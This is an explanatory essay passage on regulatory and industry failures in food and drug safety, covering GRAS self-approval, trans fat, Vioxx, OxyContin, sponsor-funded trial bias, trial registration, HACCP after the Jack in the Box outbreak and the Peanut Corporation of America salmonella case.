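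William Marler, whose law firm represented most of the Daily Harvest victims, supports the rule but thinks it wouldn't have protected his clients. The flour would still have reached the same kitchens on the same dates, though he would have had better documents for the lawsuits. He expects nobody will have to send a notice before 2029. He makes his living from such cases, but he agrees with the law firms that advise food companies about what the rule would require. He may underrate the effect of making a company write down why an ingredient is safe. The company may discover that it doesn't know, and nobody selling tara flour seems to have written down such an explanation.

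The rule could also fail in court. AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) expects a serious legal challenge, because the FDA said in 2016 that it had no express power to demand these notices. Harrison and Smith (2026), in *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule*, also regard the agency's authority as unsettled. Staffing is a practical problem too. The FDA long opposed compulsory notices on the grounds that handling them would take too many staff, according to National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026).

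Congress could settle the question of authority. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and in January 2027 will take control of the committees that oversee the FDA. Nutrition Insight's *US industry and advocates split on GRAS reform as Democrats win Congress* (2026) quotes the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, asking for FDA review of every new food chemical before sale. The supplement industry's trade association would accept a public register but wants companies to keep the right to approve their own ingredients.

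### What the states have done

California acted first, with a 2023 law that bans Red No. 3, potassium bromate, the preservative propylparaben and brominated vegetable oil from 1 January 2027. The FDA has since banned Red No. 3 and brominated vegetable oil, but not the other two. West Virginia banned seven dyes and two preservatives from school meals, and from all food starting in 2028. In December 2025, a federal judge suspended enforcement of part of the wider ban. Texas bans certain additives from free and reduced-price school meals, and National Law Review's *State Legislation Update* (2026) describes a new bill that would extend this ban to nearly all food that schools sell. Texas also passed a law requiring warning labels for 44 ingredients, and trade associations have challenged that law in court.

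New York came closest to dealing with GRAS itself. Its legislature passed a bill that would have made companies report the ingredients they had approved themselves, with the evidence, to a public state database. The Assembly passed it by 106 to 32, but businesses and labour unions lobbied against it, according to Post-Journal's *Lobbyists mount push against Food Safety, Chemical Disclosure bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NY Governor Vetoes State's Food Safety And Chemical Disclosure Act* (2026), she said that food ingredients were mainly a federal matter, that the bill would cost the state millions, that its ban on bromated flour would force most pizza and bagel makers to change their recipes, and that the FDA was already acting.

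The last reason is weak because the federal rule might never take effect, and even if it did, it would not require the safety evidence for existing ingredients that New York's bill required. CSPI (2026) had made this point in August when it urged her to sign the bill.

State laws may not last, because a draft bill in Congress would override any state rule on food ingredients that is "not identical to" the federal one, according to Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026). Large companies dislike making different recipes for different states, so a ban in California can change what people eat in Ohio. This gives the food industry a good reason to want one national rule.

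### Sesame and alloxan

The reader who posted counterexamples under Conjecture's proposal in 2023 correctly claimed that food companies were adding sesame to food to avoid being held responsible for it. A federal law that took effect in January 2023 made sesame the ninth major allergen that labels must declare. Bakeries that used sesame on some products had to clean shared equipment thoroughly to keep traces of it out of the others. Several bakeries and restaurant chains found it easier to add a little sesame flour to everything and list it as an ingredient.

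The label was accurate and the practice was legal, although the FDA said it did not support it. People with a sesame allergy, perhaps 1.5 million Americans, could no longer eat bread that had been safe for them. The rule made life harder for the people it was meant to protect, because Congress had made it cheaper to add the allergen than to keep it out. The example doesn't refute the claim about food companies, since the companies did not poison anyone secretly.

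The claim about alloxan is mostly wrong, and potassium bromate would have been a better example. Millers don't add alloxan to flour. They whiten flour with bleaching agents such as chlorine or benzoyl peroxide, and the worry is that bleaching may produce traces of alloxan. Laboratories give rats diabetes by injecting enough alloxan to destroy the cells that make insulin, but human insulin cells seem to be much more resistant to it, and there is no good evidence that eating white bread exposes anyone to a harmful dose.

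### Trans fat

The reader could also have mentioned trans fat. Manufacturers turn vegetable oil into a solid fat by heating it with a metal catalyst and bubbling hydrogen through it. Most natural unsaturated fat molecules are bent. The hydrogen straightens some by filling in their double bonds. If the manufacturer stops the process early, others keep a double bond but flip into a straight form, known as trans. Straight molecules pack closely, so the fat is firm at room temperature. It is also cheap and slow to go rancid. Procter & Gamble began selling such a fat, Crisco, in 1911, and partially hydrogenated oil later went into margarine, biscuits, pastry and frying oil.

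The oil counted as GRAS because people had been eating it for a long time. The standard calculation would not have caught the problem, because animals can't eat a hundred times as much trans fat as people did. Americans got about 2 per cent of their calories from industrial trans fat as late as 2003, and a hundred times that share would be twice an animal's whole diet. Regulators can set such a large safety margin only for something people eat in small amounts, such as a dye eaten in milligrams.

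In 1990 the Dutch scientists Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan published a trial of trans fat in people. They gave 59 healthy volunteers three diets for three weeks each, in random order. The diets differed almost only in the source of a tenth of the calories, which was oleic acid (the main fat in olive oil), trans fat or saturated fat. The researchers then measured LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, high levels of which are linked to a lower risk. The table shows how levels on the other two diets differed from those on the oleic acid diet, in milligrams per decilitre of blood.

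| Diet | LDL cholesterol | HDL cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| Trans fat | +14 | −7 |
| Saturated fat | +18 | 0 |

Trans fat raised LDL nearly as much as saturated fat did, and it also lowered HDL. Many people had switched from butter to margarine to protect their hearts, some of them on the advice of health campaigners. In the 1980s CSPI had pressed restaurant chains to stop frying in beef fat, and the chains mostly changed to partially hydrogenated oil.

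The volunteers in the trial ate several times more trans fat than most people do, and three weeks is too short to see heart attacks. A 2006 review combined several long studies of people's ordinary diets and found that people who got an extra 2 per cent of their calories from trans fat had a 23 per cent higher risk of heart disease. People who ate a lot of trans fat may have been less healthy in other ways, which the researchers could only partly correct for. But the randomised trial had already shown that trans fat worsens cholesterol, so the association was unlikely to be a coincidence.

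### Labels, limits and bans

Denmark acted first, in 2003, by limiting industrial trans fat to 2 per cent of the fat in any food, which practically removed it. In the United States, CSPI petitioned the FDA in 1994 to require trans fat labelling, and the agency made it compulsory from 2006.

An American label could list trans fat as zero if a serving contained less than half a gram. Someone who ate five servings a day with 0.4 g each would get 2 g from food labelled as having none. That is about 0.9 per cent of the calories in a 2,000-calorie diet and, if the 2006 review is right, would raise the risk of heart disease by about a tenth. Even so, the FDA estimated that average intake fell from 4.6 g a day in 2003 to about 1 g in 2012. It probably fell largely because companies changed their recipes to avoid printing an embarrassing number, and the new recipes also helped customers who never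 read labels.

New York City banned the fat from restaurants in stages in 2007 and 2008, and several other counties in the state followed. Eric Brandt and colleagues (2017) used this as a natural experiment. They compared hospital admissions in 11 counties with restrictions and 25 without, between 2002 and 2013. Admissions were falling everywhere, but three or more years after a ban they had fallen further in the counties that had one:

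| Cause of admission | Extra fall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or stroke | 6.2% | 3.2% to 9.2% |
| Heart attack | 7.8% | 2.8% to 12.7% |
| Stroke | 3.6% | −0.4% to 7.6% |

The figure for strokes alone could be due to chance. The one for heart attacks probably isn't, but New York City was also discouraging smoking and putting calorie counts on menus, and the researchers could not remove every effect of such policies. Based on the 2006 review, a ban would need to cut trans fat by about 0.8 per cent of calories, or 1.7 g per person per day, to prevent 7.8 per cent of heart attacks. Another study found that the trans fat in an average fast-food purchase in New York City fell by 2.4 g after the ban. Most people don't eat fast food every day, so the ban may not explain the whole fall in heart attacks, but it could plausibly explain a good part of it. A study comparing Denmark with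 similar countries also found fewer deaths from heart disease after Denmark's limit than its earlier trend would suggest.

In June 2015, the FDA decided that partially hydrogenated oil was no longer "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) and gave most companies three years to stop using it. The decision came more than a century after Crisco went on sale and 25 years after the Dutch trial.

### Whether anyone hid it

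For most of the century, hardly anyone studied whether trans fat was harmful. Fred Kummerow, an American biochemist, reported in 1957 that he and his colleagues had found trans fat in the tissues of people who had died, and he spent decades arguing that it was dangerous. Feeding trials in the 1960s and 1970s gave conflicting results, partly because they generally measured total cholesterol rather than LDL and HDL separately. In the Dutch figures, trans fat raises LDL by 14 and lowers HDL by 7, so total cholesterol rises by only 7, compared with 18 for saturated fat. A researcher who measured only the total would have concluded that trans fat was the healthier of the two.

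The edible-oil industry's trade association disputed the work of early critics such as the nutritionist Mary Enig, and after 1990 it objected that Mensink and Katan had used unrealistic amounts of trans fat. But the industry also helped pay for a longer American trial with more ordinary amounts, which confirmed in 1994 that trans fat raises LDL, and the results were published in a scientific journal. Unilever removed most of the trans fat from its European margarines in the 1990s, before any government required it. Companies can lobby against a finding without concealing it, and no one seems to have found a company that secretly knew trans fat caused heart attacks before scientists did.

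The ignorance was avoidable, though, because researchers could have run much the same trial as Mensink and Katan by the 1970s. It needed only 59 people, nine weeks and blood tests. No law required such a trial, because the oil was already on sale and everyone assumed it was safe. After 1990 the problem was mostly inaction. The evidence had been published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, yet the FDA took nine years to turn the 1994 petition into a labelling rule. Kummerow petitioned for a ban in 2009, got no answer and sued the agency in 2013, and he was 100 by the time it agreed with him.

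American government scientists estimated that removing the trans fat still in food around 2012 would prevent 3,000 to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year. At that rate, trans fat would have killed 75,000 to 175,000 people in the 25 years between the Dutch trial and the FDA's decision. The toll may have been higher, because people ate several times as much trans fat for much of that period. These estimates depend partly on studies of ordinary diets and could be well off. By contrast, Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people, and Congress changed the law within a year. Doctors could identify those victims, but nobody can tell which heart attacks trans fat caused, because heart attacks are common without it.

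## Vioxx and OxyContin

Nobody seems to have known privately that trans fat caused heart attacks. But Merck, which made the painkiller Vioxx, and Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, knew more about their drugs than they told doctors. Both companies used FDA approval to sell these drugs to millions of people.

### The VIGOR trial

Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes. COX-2 contributes to pain and swelling, while COX-1 protects the stomach lining and helps blood clot. By one estimate, the older drugs were killing 16,500 Americans a year through bleeding and other damage to the gut. Vioxx blocked mainly COX-2, so it was expected to give the same relief with fewer ulcers.

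Merck ran a large randomized trial, VIGOR, to show this advantage. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) describes the trial, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or Vioxx for a median of nine months. The Vioxx dose was twice the highest that the FDA had approved for long-term use. Patients who needed aspirin could not take part. The table combines the trial's stomach results with the heart attack counts that the journal published five years later.

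| Outcome | Vioxx (4,047 patients) | Naproxen (4,029 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeding and similar events | 56 | 121 |
| Serious events among these | 16 | 37 |
| Heart attacks counted for the article | 17 | 4 |
| All heart attacks in the trial | 20 | 4 |

The patients on Vioxx had 21 fewer serious stomach events and 16 more heart attacks. That might be a reasonable trade-off for someone with a history of bleeding ulcers and a healthy heart, but it is a bad one for most people.

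Readers of the article could not easily have worked this out. It gave heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4 on Vioxx and 0.1 on naproxen, and presented the difference as a reduction with naproxen, on the theory that naproxen had protected patients' hearts by making their blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does. The theory was reasonable, and the trial had no placebo group that could have refuted it. But to explain the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80 per cent of heart attacks, and aspirin prevents roughly a quarter to a third. Later studies disagreed about whether naproxen protected the heart at all.

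### Three missing heart attacks

The article left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking Vioxx. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, told its readers that at least two of the article's authors had known about these heart attacks four and a half months before publication. Lawyers suing Merck had obtained a memo that proved this. The editors also found from a computer disk that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was submitted.

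Adding the three omitted heart attacks raises the ratio of heart attacks between the groups only from 4.25 to 5. But the omission also supported a more reassuring claim. The article reported that 4 per cent of the patients had heart conditions for which they should have been taking aspirin, and that these patients had 38 per cent of the heart attacks. Among the other patients, it reported no statistically significant difference between the drugs. All three omitted heart attacks were in this second group, where they raised the count on Vioxx from nine to twelve, against four on naproxen. Even that difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. But neither comparison should have reassured doctors, because a trial with so few heart attacks could easily miss a doubling of the risk.

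Merck replied that the three heart attacks came after the cut-off date for heart data. According to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation*, Merck also pointed out that it had told the FDA about them in 2000 and presented them at a public meeting in February 2001. This fairly answers the charge that Merck hid them from everyone. But the trial kept counting stomach events for about a month after it stopped counting heart attacks, which gave the drug's benefit more time to show up than its main harm.

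The journal's editors had known about the extra heart attacks since 2001 but assumed that the authors had learned of them too late. They left the article uncorrected until the memo emerged in a lawsuit. The journal had sold more than 900,000 reprints of the article, most to Merck. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, examines this period, when Merck was also asking the FDA to approve Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis.

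### Twenty-two months to change a label

The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000, but the Vioxx label did not mention the heart attacks until April 2002. Senator Charles Grassley complained about the 22-month delay at a Senate Finance Committee hearing (*FDA, Merck and Vioxx*, 2004). At that time the FDA could not order a company to change a label. It had to negotiate the wording, and its main threat was to take the drug off the market.

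Merck had more than 3,000 sales representatives visiting doctors. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memo by a Democratic congressman, is based on more than 20,000 pages of Merck's internal documents. After an FDA committee voted that doctors should hear about the heart attacks, Merck told its representatives not to bring up the VIGOR trial. If a doctor asked, they were to answer, "I cannot discuss the study with you." They could show the doctor a "Cardiovascular Card", which left out the trial and made Vioxx look 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs. The FDA considered the data behind the card unsuitable for judging safety. Waxman had no such documents from other companies, so he could not say whether Merck was unusual.

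In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck to stop promoting the naproxen theory as though it were settled. California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about 'Misleading' Arthritis Drug Ads* quotes the agency as saying that "no adequate and well-controlled studies" supported the theory. In HarrisMartin's *Merck Defends Actions Prior to Vioxx Recall*, Merck executive Kenneth Frazier says that the letter concerned three specific kinds of promotion and did not say that Vioxx caused heart attacks. He was right about the letter, but in 2001 nobody knew whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, and Merck was telling doctors that it didn't.

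Neither the letter nor the new label did much to reduce sales, which reached $2.5 billion in 2003. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, told the senators that doctors kept prescribing the high dose as often as before.

### The trial that ended sales

Merck also ran the trial that led to Vioxx's withdrawal. To test whether the drug could prevent polyps, which are growths in the colon, the APPROVe trial gave 2,586 patients either 25 mg a day or a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 on the placebo. A placebo can't protect the heart, so the earlier explanation, that the comparison drug was protective, couldn't account for this difference. According to *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006), the board monitoring the patients' safety recommended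 stopping APPROVe, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004.

By then American pharmacists had dispensed about 107 million prescriptions for it. Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They took the risks from Merck's own trials, five times normal at high doses, which made up 17.6 per cent of prescriptions, and twice normal at standard doses. The extra risk was therefore four times the background rate at high doses and equal to it at standard doses. Studies of similar patients put the background rate between 7.9 and 12.4 cases per 1,000 people a year. If an average prescription lasted about 25 days, patients took Vioxx for 7.3 million years altogether, and the lower figure is:

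7,300,000 × (0.176 × 4 + 0.824 × 1) × 0.0079 ≈ 88,000

Replacing 0.0079 with 0.0124 gives about 138,000. Graham thought that 30–40 per cent of these people had died.

The calculation depends heavily on the fivefold risk, which comes from 24 heart attacks and has a statistical range of 1.7 to 20. That estimate would be too high if naproxen slightly protects the heart. An earlier version of the calculation, based on the medical records of 1.4 million Californians taking Vioxx or similar painkillers, gave nearly 28,000 extra cases, a figure Graham called extremely conservative. The harm would have been hard to see in national statistics, because even 140,000 cases over five years would have added only about 2 per cent to the country's heart attacks.

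Merck fought the lawsuits one at a time and won most of those that reached a verdict. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 of them without admitting fault. That was less than two years of peak Vioxx sales. In 2011 it pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over its marketing of the drug and agreed to pay $950 million.

### OxyContin

Oxycodone is an opioid, a relative of morphine, and OxyContin releases it slowly over about twelve hours. The FDA approved the tablets in December 1995 with an unusual claim on the label that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue had no clinical studies supporting this. Anyone who crushed a tablet got the whole dose at once. The FDA official who oversaw the review later took a job at Purdue.

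The sentence was very useful to Purdue's sales force, which more than doubled between 1996 and 2000. Purdue bought data on which doctors prescribed the most opioids and sent its representatives to them. In 2001 the representatives' bonuses averaged about $71,500, more than their average salary. Representatives told doctors that fewer than 1 per cent of patients would become addicted. The usual source for this kind of figure was a five-sentence letter to a journal in 1980, which reported four cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who had received an opioid. The letter did not follow people who, like Purdue's customers, took opioids at home for months. OxyContin sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to nearly $1.1 billion in 2000. In 2001 the FDA removed the sentence about abuse from the label and added its most serious kind of warning.

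In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to a felony, admitting that some of its staff, intending to defraud or mislead, had marketed OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. The company and three executives paid about $634 million, and nobody went to prison. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty again, to paying doctors to prescribe its drugs and to misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to stop illegal supply. Much of this conduct came after the first plea.

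Purdue went bankrupt in 2019 because of lawsuits. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have shielded its owners, the Sackler family, from further claims, including those by people who had not agreed to the settlement. The states then negotiated more money, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *Attorney General Rayfield Announces that Purdue/Sackler $7.4 Billion Opioid Settlement Takes Effect*. A federal court sentenced Purdue on 28 April 2026, and KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect* puts the penalties at $5.5 billion. The Justice Department had agreed to collect only $225 million of that, to leave more for other claimants.

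The $7.4 billion settlement took effect on 1 May 2026, and Purdue shut down. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma* sets out the terms. A foundation owns the successor company, Knoa Pharma, which may sell opioids but may not advertise them, lobby, or tie its employees' pay to opioid sales. The Sacklers may not sell opioids in the United States. They paid $1.5 billion at once and owe another $1.4 billion by May 2029, with the rest due over the settlement's 15 years. They had taken about $11 billion out of Purdue in the decade before its bankruptcy, though much of that went to taxes. Pennsylvania expected its first payment in late 2026, according to WPXI's *More than $205M coming to Pennsylvania as part of Purdue/Sackler opioid settlement*.

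### Five states that Purdue mostly avoided

Americans were dying of overdoses before OxyContin, and most opioid deaths in recent years have involved illegal fentanyl, so Purdue's share of the blame is hard to measure. Abby Alpert and three other economists found a good way to estimate it in 2022. When OxyContin went on sale, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to write opioid prescriptions on special triplicate forms, with one copy for the state. Purdue's own market research, which came out in court, found that doctors there disliked the extra paperwork and scrutiny. The company expected poor sales in those states and seems to have marketed less to them.

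In the years after the launch, pharmacies in these five states received less than half as much OxyContin per person as those elsewhere. Before 1996, the five states had more overdose deaths than the rest of the country. Soon afterwards they had fewer, and the gap was still growing twenty years later. The economists estimate that the other states would have had about a third fewer overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 if they had started with the same rule.

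Five states is a small sample, and the forms may have discouraged other careless prescribing as well. But the reversal came just after OxyContin's launch, and nothing else at the time explains it as well. The gap also lasted long after all five states had dropped the forms. Purdue made the tablets harder to crush in 2010, but this did not undo the harm, because many people who were already addicted switched to heroin.

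### Who pays for the trial

Trials paid for by the manufacturer tend to favour its product, even if Merck and Purdue are unusually bad examples. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 studies that compared these trials with others. The manufacturer-funded trials reported favourable results for a product's benefits 27 per cent more often and reached favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often, though their methods were no worse by the standard measures.

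Some of this difference may be innocent, since a company will avoid paying for a large trial of a drug that it expects to fail. But a sponsor can also influence the result through choices that a checklist of methods won't catch, such as a weak competitor, a convenient dose or an early cut-off date. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of Celebrex, Vioxx's main rival. The trial's authors published six months of results showing fewer ulcers, although they already had twelve months of data showing no advantage. The sponsor may also write the article. In *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, the first author of another Vioxx trial recalls that Merck designed and ran the trial, then wrote the first draft of the article and sent it to him for editing. AI developers have a similar interest in the results when they test their own models.

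A company can also leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the FDA, and his colleagues checked for this in 2008 by comparing 74 trials of antidepressants that companies had registered with the agency against what appeared in journals:

| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
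| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have thought 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's reviewers thought 51 per cent had. The drugs still beat a placebo when Turner's team included all the data, but the journal articles exaggerated the benefit by about a third. The companies had not deceived the FDA, which had seen the failures before it approved the drugs, but they had left doctors with a much more favourable view of the drugs than the FDA had.

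### Announcing the question first

One remedy is trial registration, in which researchers publicly record a trial and its main outcome before they have the results. It makes a missing trial easier to notice, and also makes it harder to choose the outcome afterwards. Suppose that a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If researchers record ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one looks good is:

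1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

Researchers who can pick their main outcome at the end will therefore find that more than a fifth of useless drugs work.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked for this effect in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The institute's researchers had to start registering their trials in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published later. Kaplan and Irvin noted that researchers could have claimed success in nearly half of the later trials if they had been free to choose another outcome.

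Registration is a plausible explanation, but the study compared two periods and was not an experiment. Heart patients were already getting much better treatment by 2000, so a new drug had less left to improve, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. The government funded these trials, so they provide little direct evidence about companies, but they do suggest that researchers with no product to sell can also fool themselves.

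The leading medical journals began to require trials to be registered in 2005, and a 2007 law required companies and universities to post the results of many trials. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that only 41 per cent of the trials with results due under the law had reported them on time. Companies did better than universities and hospitals.

### In defence of the companies and the FDA

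Merck did pay for the two trials that revealed the danger of Vioxx, and it withdrew the drug without an order from the FDA, which might never have given one. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market with stronger warnings, because some patients did well on it and not on anything else. But ten of the panel's members had ties to the makers of such drugs, and nine of those ten voted for its return. Without those ten, the panel would have voted 14 to 8 against it.

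Critics of the FDA often blame user fees, which drug companies have paid since 1992 to fund the review of their own products. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for a new drug with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The fees let the FDA hire hundreds of reviewers, and typical review times fell from about two years to about one. The FDA keeps the fee even if it rejects the drug.

Faster review also saves lives. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the fees had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by bringing them drugs sooner, and had lost them at most 56,000 years through drugs that proved unsafe. Graham's estimate is hard to reconcile with that upper limit, because it implies at least 26,000 deaths from Vioxx alone. Those deaths would exceed the limit if the victims lost just over two years of life each. But we can't blame the fees for all those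 deaths, since a slower FDA would probably have approved Vioxx on the same evidence some months later.

The restriction on how the FDA could spend the fees did more damage. For the first ten years, it could use them only to review new drugs, not to monitor drugs already on sale, so it became much better at approving drugs than at monitoring them afterward. Congress has since relaxed this restriction. In 2007, partly because of Vioxx, it also gave the FDA the power to order new safety studies and label changes.

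A company also has its own reasons to be honest with the FDA because, as Carpenter and Ezell argue, it will need the agency's trust for its next drug. This argument fits Merck better than Purdue. Merck had many other products and shareholders who could sell, and on the day it withdrew Vioxx its shares lost about a quarter of their value, or more than $25 billion, several times what it later paid in the settlement. Purdue belonged to one family and made most of its money from OxyContin, so it had much less reason to give up sales to keep the FDA's trust.

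Lawsuits can affect even companies that don't care about their reputation. They also uncover evidence that regulators and journals miss, including the Merck memo and more than 30 million documents that Purdue and the Sacklers must now make public. At the Vioxx hearing, Senator Max Baucus warned that a bill then before Congress would give makers of FDA-approved drugs new protection from lawsuits. The bill failed, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a label does not generally protect a brand-name manufacturer from claims that its warnings were inadequate.

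But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it expects to pay more than it earns. Claims take years, and each patient must show that the drug caused the injury, which is hard when the injury is a heart attack. Purdue's penalty in 2007 equaled several months of OxyContin sales, and the company kept selling the drug for another nineteen years.

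## Contaminated food and the auditors companies pay

On 13 January 1993 a doctor in Washington state reported a cluster of children with kidney failure and a rise in emergency room visits for bloody diarrhoea. Within five days investigators had traced the illness to hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box, and a recall had begun. *Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections from Hamburgers*, a report by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), calls the company "chain A". More than 700 people in four states fell ill and four children died, according to the CDC's *Defining Moments in MMWR History*.

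### Hamburgers from chain A

The cause was E. coli O157:H7, a strain of bacteria that lives in the guts of healthy cattle and can get onto meat at slaughter. On a steak it stays on the surface, where cooking kills it, but grinding spreads it through the meat, so an undercooked burger can be dangerous in the middle. Food Safety News' *Jack in the Box E. coli Outbreak 25th Anniversary* reports that local health departments and the parent company's own employees had warned it about the undercooking. Washington had recently raised its minimum cooking temperature for burgers to 155°F (68°C), but the chain was still following the older federal standard of 140°F.

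The recall recovered only about 20 per cent of the suspect patties. It would have started even later if the outbreak had begun elsewhere. *Lessons in surveillance* (Infectious Disease News, 2012) explains that Washington required doctors to report this infection, while most states did not. A child in San Diego had died of it after falling ill in December, and nobody there had connected the case to hamburgers. Laboratories in Las Vegas were not using the test that detects the strain. The CDC thought the other three states might never have recognised the outbreak without Washington's discovery.

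Before Michael Taylor took over the US Department of Agriculture's meat inspection service, FSIS, in 1994, the department did not consider bacteria on raw meat its responsibility. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Meat and Poultry Safety Regulations Should Reflect Latest Science* (2019), Taylor recalls that the agency did not hold meat companies responsible either, because it expected customers to kill the bacteria by cooking. In his first speech to the industry, he announced that raw ground beef containing E. coli O157:H7 was adulterated and that the agency would keep it off the market. Delmont's *Assorted News Briefs* (1994) describes the shock among meat companies, which wanted formal rule-making first. The companies sued and lost.

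### Checking the cooking instead of the burger

A company cannot make ground beef safe just by testing it. Suppose one patty in 1,000 is contaminated. A sample of 60 patties would miss the contamination about 94 per cent of the time (0.999⁶⁰). A much larger sample would be more reliable, but each test destroys a patty. The food company Pillsbury faced this problem in the 1960s when it made meals for astronauts, and it helped develop a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP).

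The idea is to find the steps where a hazard can be controlled and check those steps every time. For a restaurant hamburger, the hazard is bacteria in the middle of the patty, and the critical control point is the grill. The restaurant sets a limit, such as 155°F at the centre, which the FDA recommended after the outbreak. A cook measures the temperature of patties from each batch and writes it down. If a patty is too cool, the cook puts it back on the grill. If the grill turns out to be faulty, the restaurant throws away everything cooked since the last good reading. Someone else checks the thermometer and the records.

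FSIS required meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP in 1996. Until then, FSIS says, its inspectors had relied heavily on sight, smell and touch, which cannot detect bacteria. Under the new rule, each company wrote its own safety plan, and some inspectors joked that HACCP stood for "have a cup of coffee and pray". Slaughterhouses sell raw meat, so they have no step as reliable as cooking for killing bacteria, but they can treat carcasses with steam, hot water or acid and chill them quickly. The rule also required slaughterhouses to test for ordinary E. coli, a sign of faecal contamination, and limited how often Salmonella could turn up in the agency's own samples.

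### One infection fell and another did not

Reported E. coli O157:H7 infections did fall. FSIS's *Timeline of Events Related to E. coli O157:H7* gives a rate of 2.1 per 100,000 people in 1997 and a target of 1.0 by 2010. The rate was about 0.9 in 2004 and again in 2010. But most of the fall came between 2002 and 2004, at least eight years after the strain became illegal in ground beef. In October 2002 FSIS ordered every beef producer to reassess its HACCP plan, because more cattle were carrying the strain than previously thought. The share of ground beef samples containing the strain then dropped from about 0.8 per cent in 2002 to under 0.2 per cent in 2004. A huge beef recall in the summer of 2002 had also frightened the industry, so the order may not explain the whole drop.

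Progress against Salmonella has been more disappointing. Penn State Food Safety's *25 Years of HACCP Regulation for Meat* (2021) quotes a study that found contamination of chicken carcasses fell by 56 per cent between 1995 and 2000, preventing about 190,000 illnesses a year by 2000. Yet the CDC said in 2011 that Salmonella infections overall had not fallen in fifteen years. People also catch Salmonella from eggs, vegetables and pets, whereas E. coli O157:H7 is easier to control at a few points because it comes mostly from cattle.

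The law was weaker too. Salmonella in raw chicken is generally legal, and in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not close a meat plant just for failing the Salmonella tests.

Market pressure also made hamburgers safer after the deaths. Jack in the Box lost so many customers that it nearly went out of business. It hired a food safety specialist, introduced HACCP in its restaurants years before the government required it of meat plants, and made its suppliers test their beef.

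### A "superior" peanut factory

Large food buyers often want proof that a supplier's factory is clean, and the supplier usually provides it by hiring an auditor. In March 2008 an auditor from AIB International, a private inspection company, rated the Peanut Corporation of America's factory in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". Peanut Corporation paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. He was an expert in fresh produce and, according to the *New York Times*, did not know that peanuts could readily carry Salmonella.

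The factory's peanut butter and paste went into hundreds of other companies' products. The Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case* reports that more than 700 people in 46 states had confirmed infections, and that the CDC's projections put the true number above 22,000, with nine deaths. The company had shipped peanut products before it had test results, and sometimes after the tests had found Salmonella. When a manager warned that results were late, the company's president, Stewart Parnell, replied, "Just ship it." Managers forged certificates saying the food was free of dangerous bacteria, even when nobody had tested it.

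A court sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison in 2015, by far the harshest penalty in any American food safety case. McKenna (2015) reports in *Peanut Poison Case Warns Food Companies to Take Salmonella Seriously* that the judge said Parnell's actions were "driven simply by the desire to profit".

Kellogg, which relied on the audits, lost about $70 million recalling crackers and biscuits. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the Blakely factory in 2002 and to another Peanut Corporation factory in 2006, and both times decided not to buy. The comparison is imperfect because the visits were years apart, but it suggests that private inspection can work when the inspector answers to the buyer, who will suffer if the food is bad.

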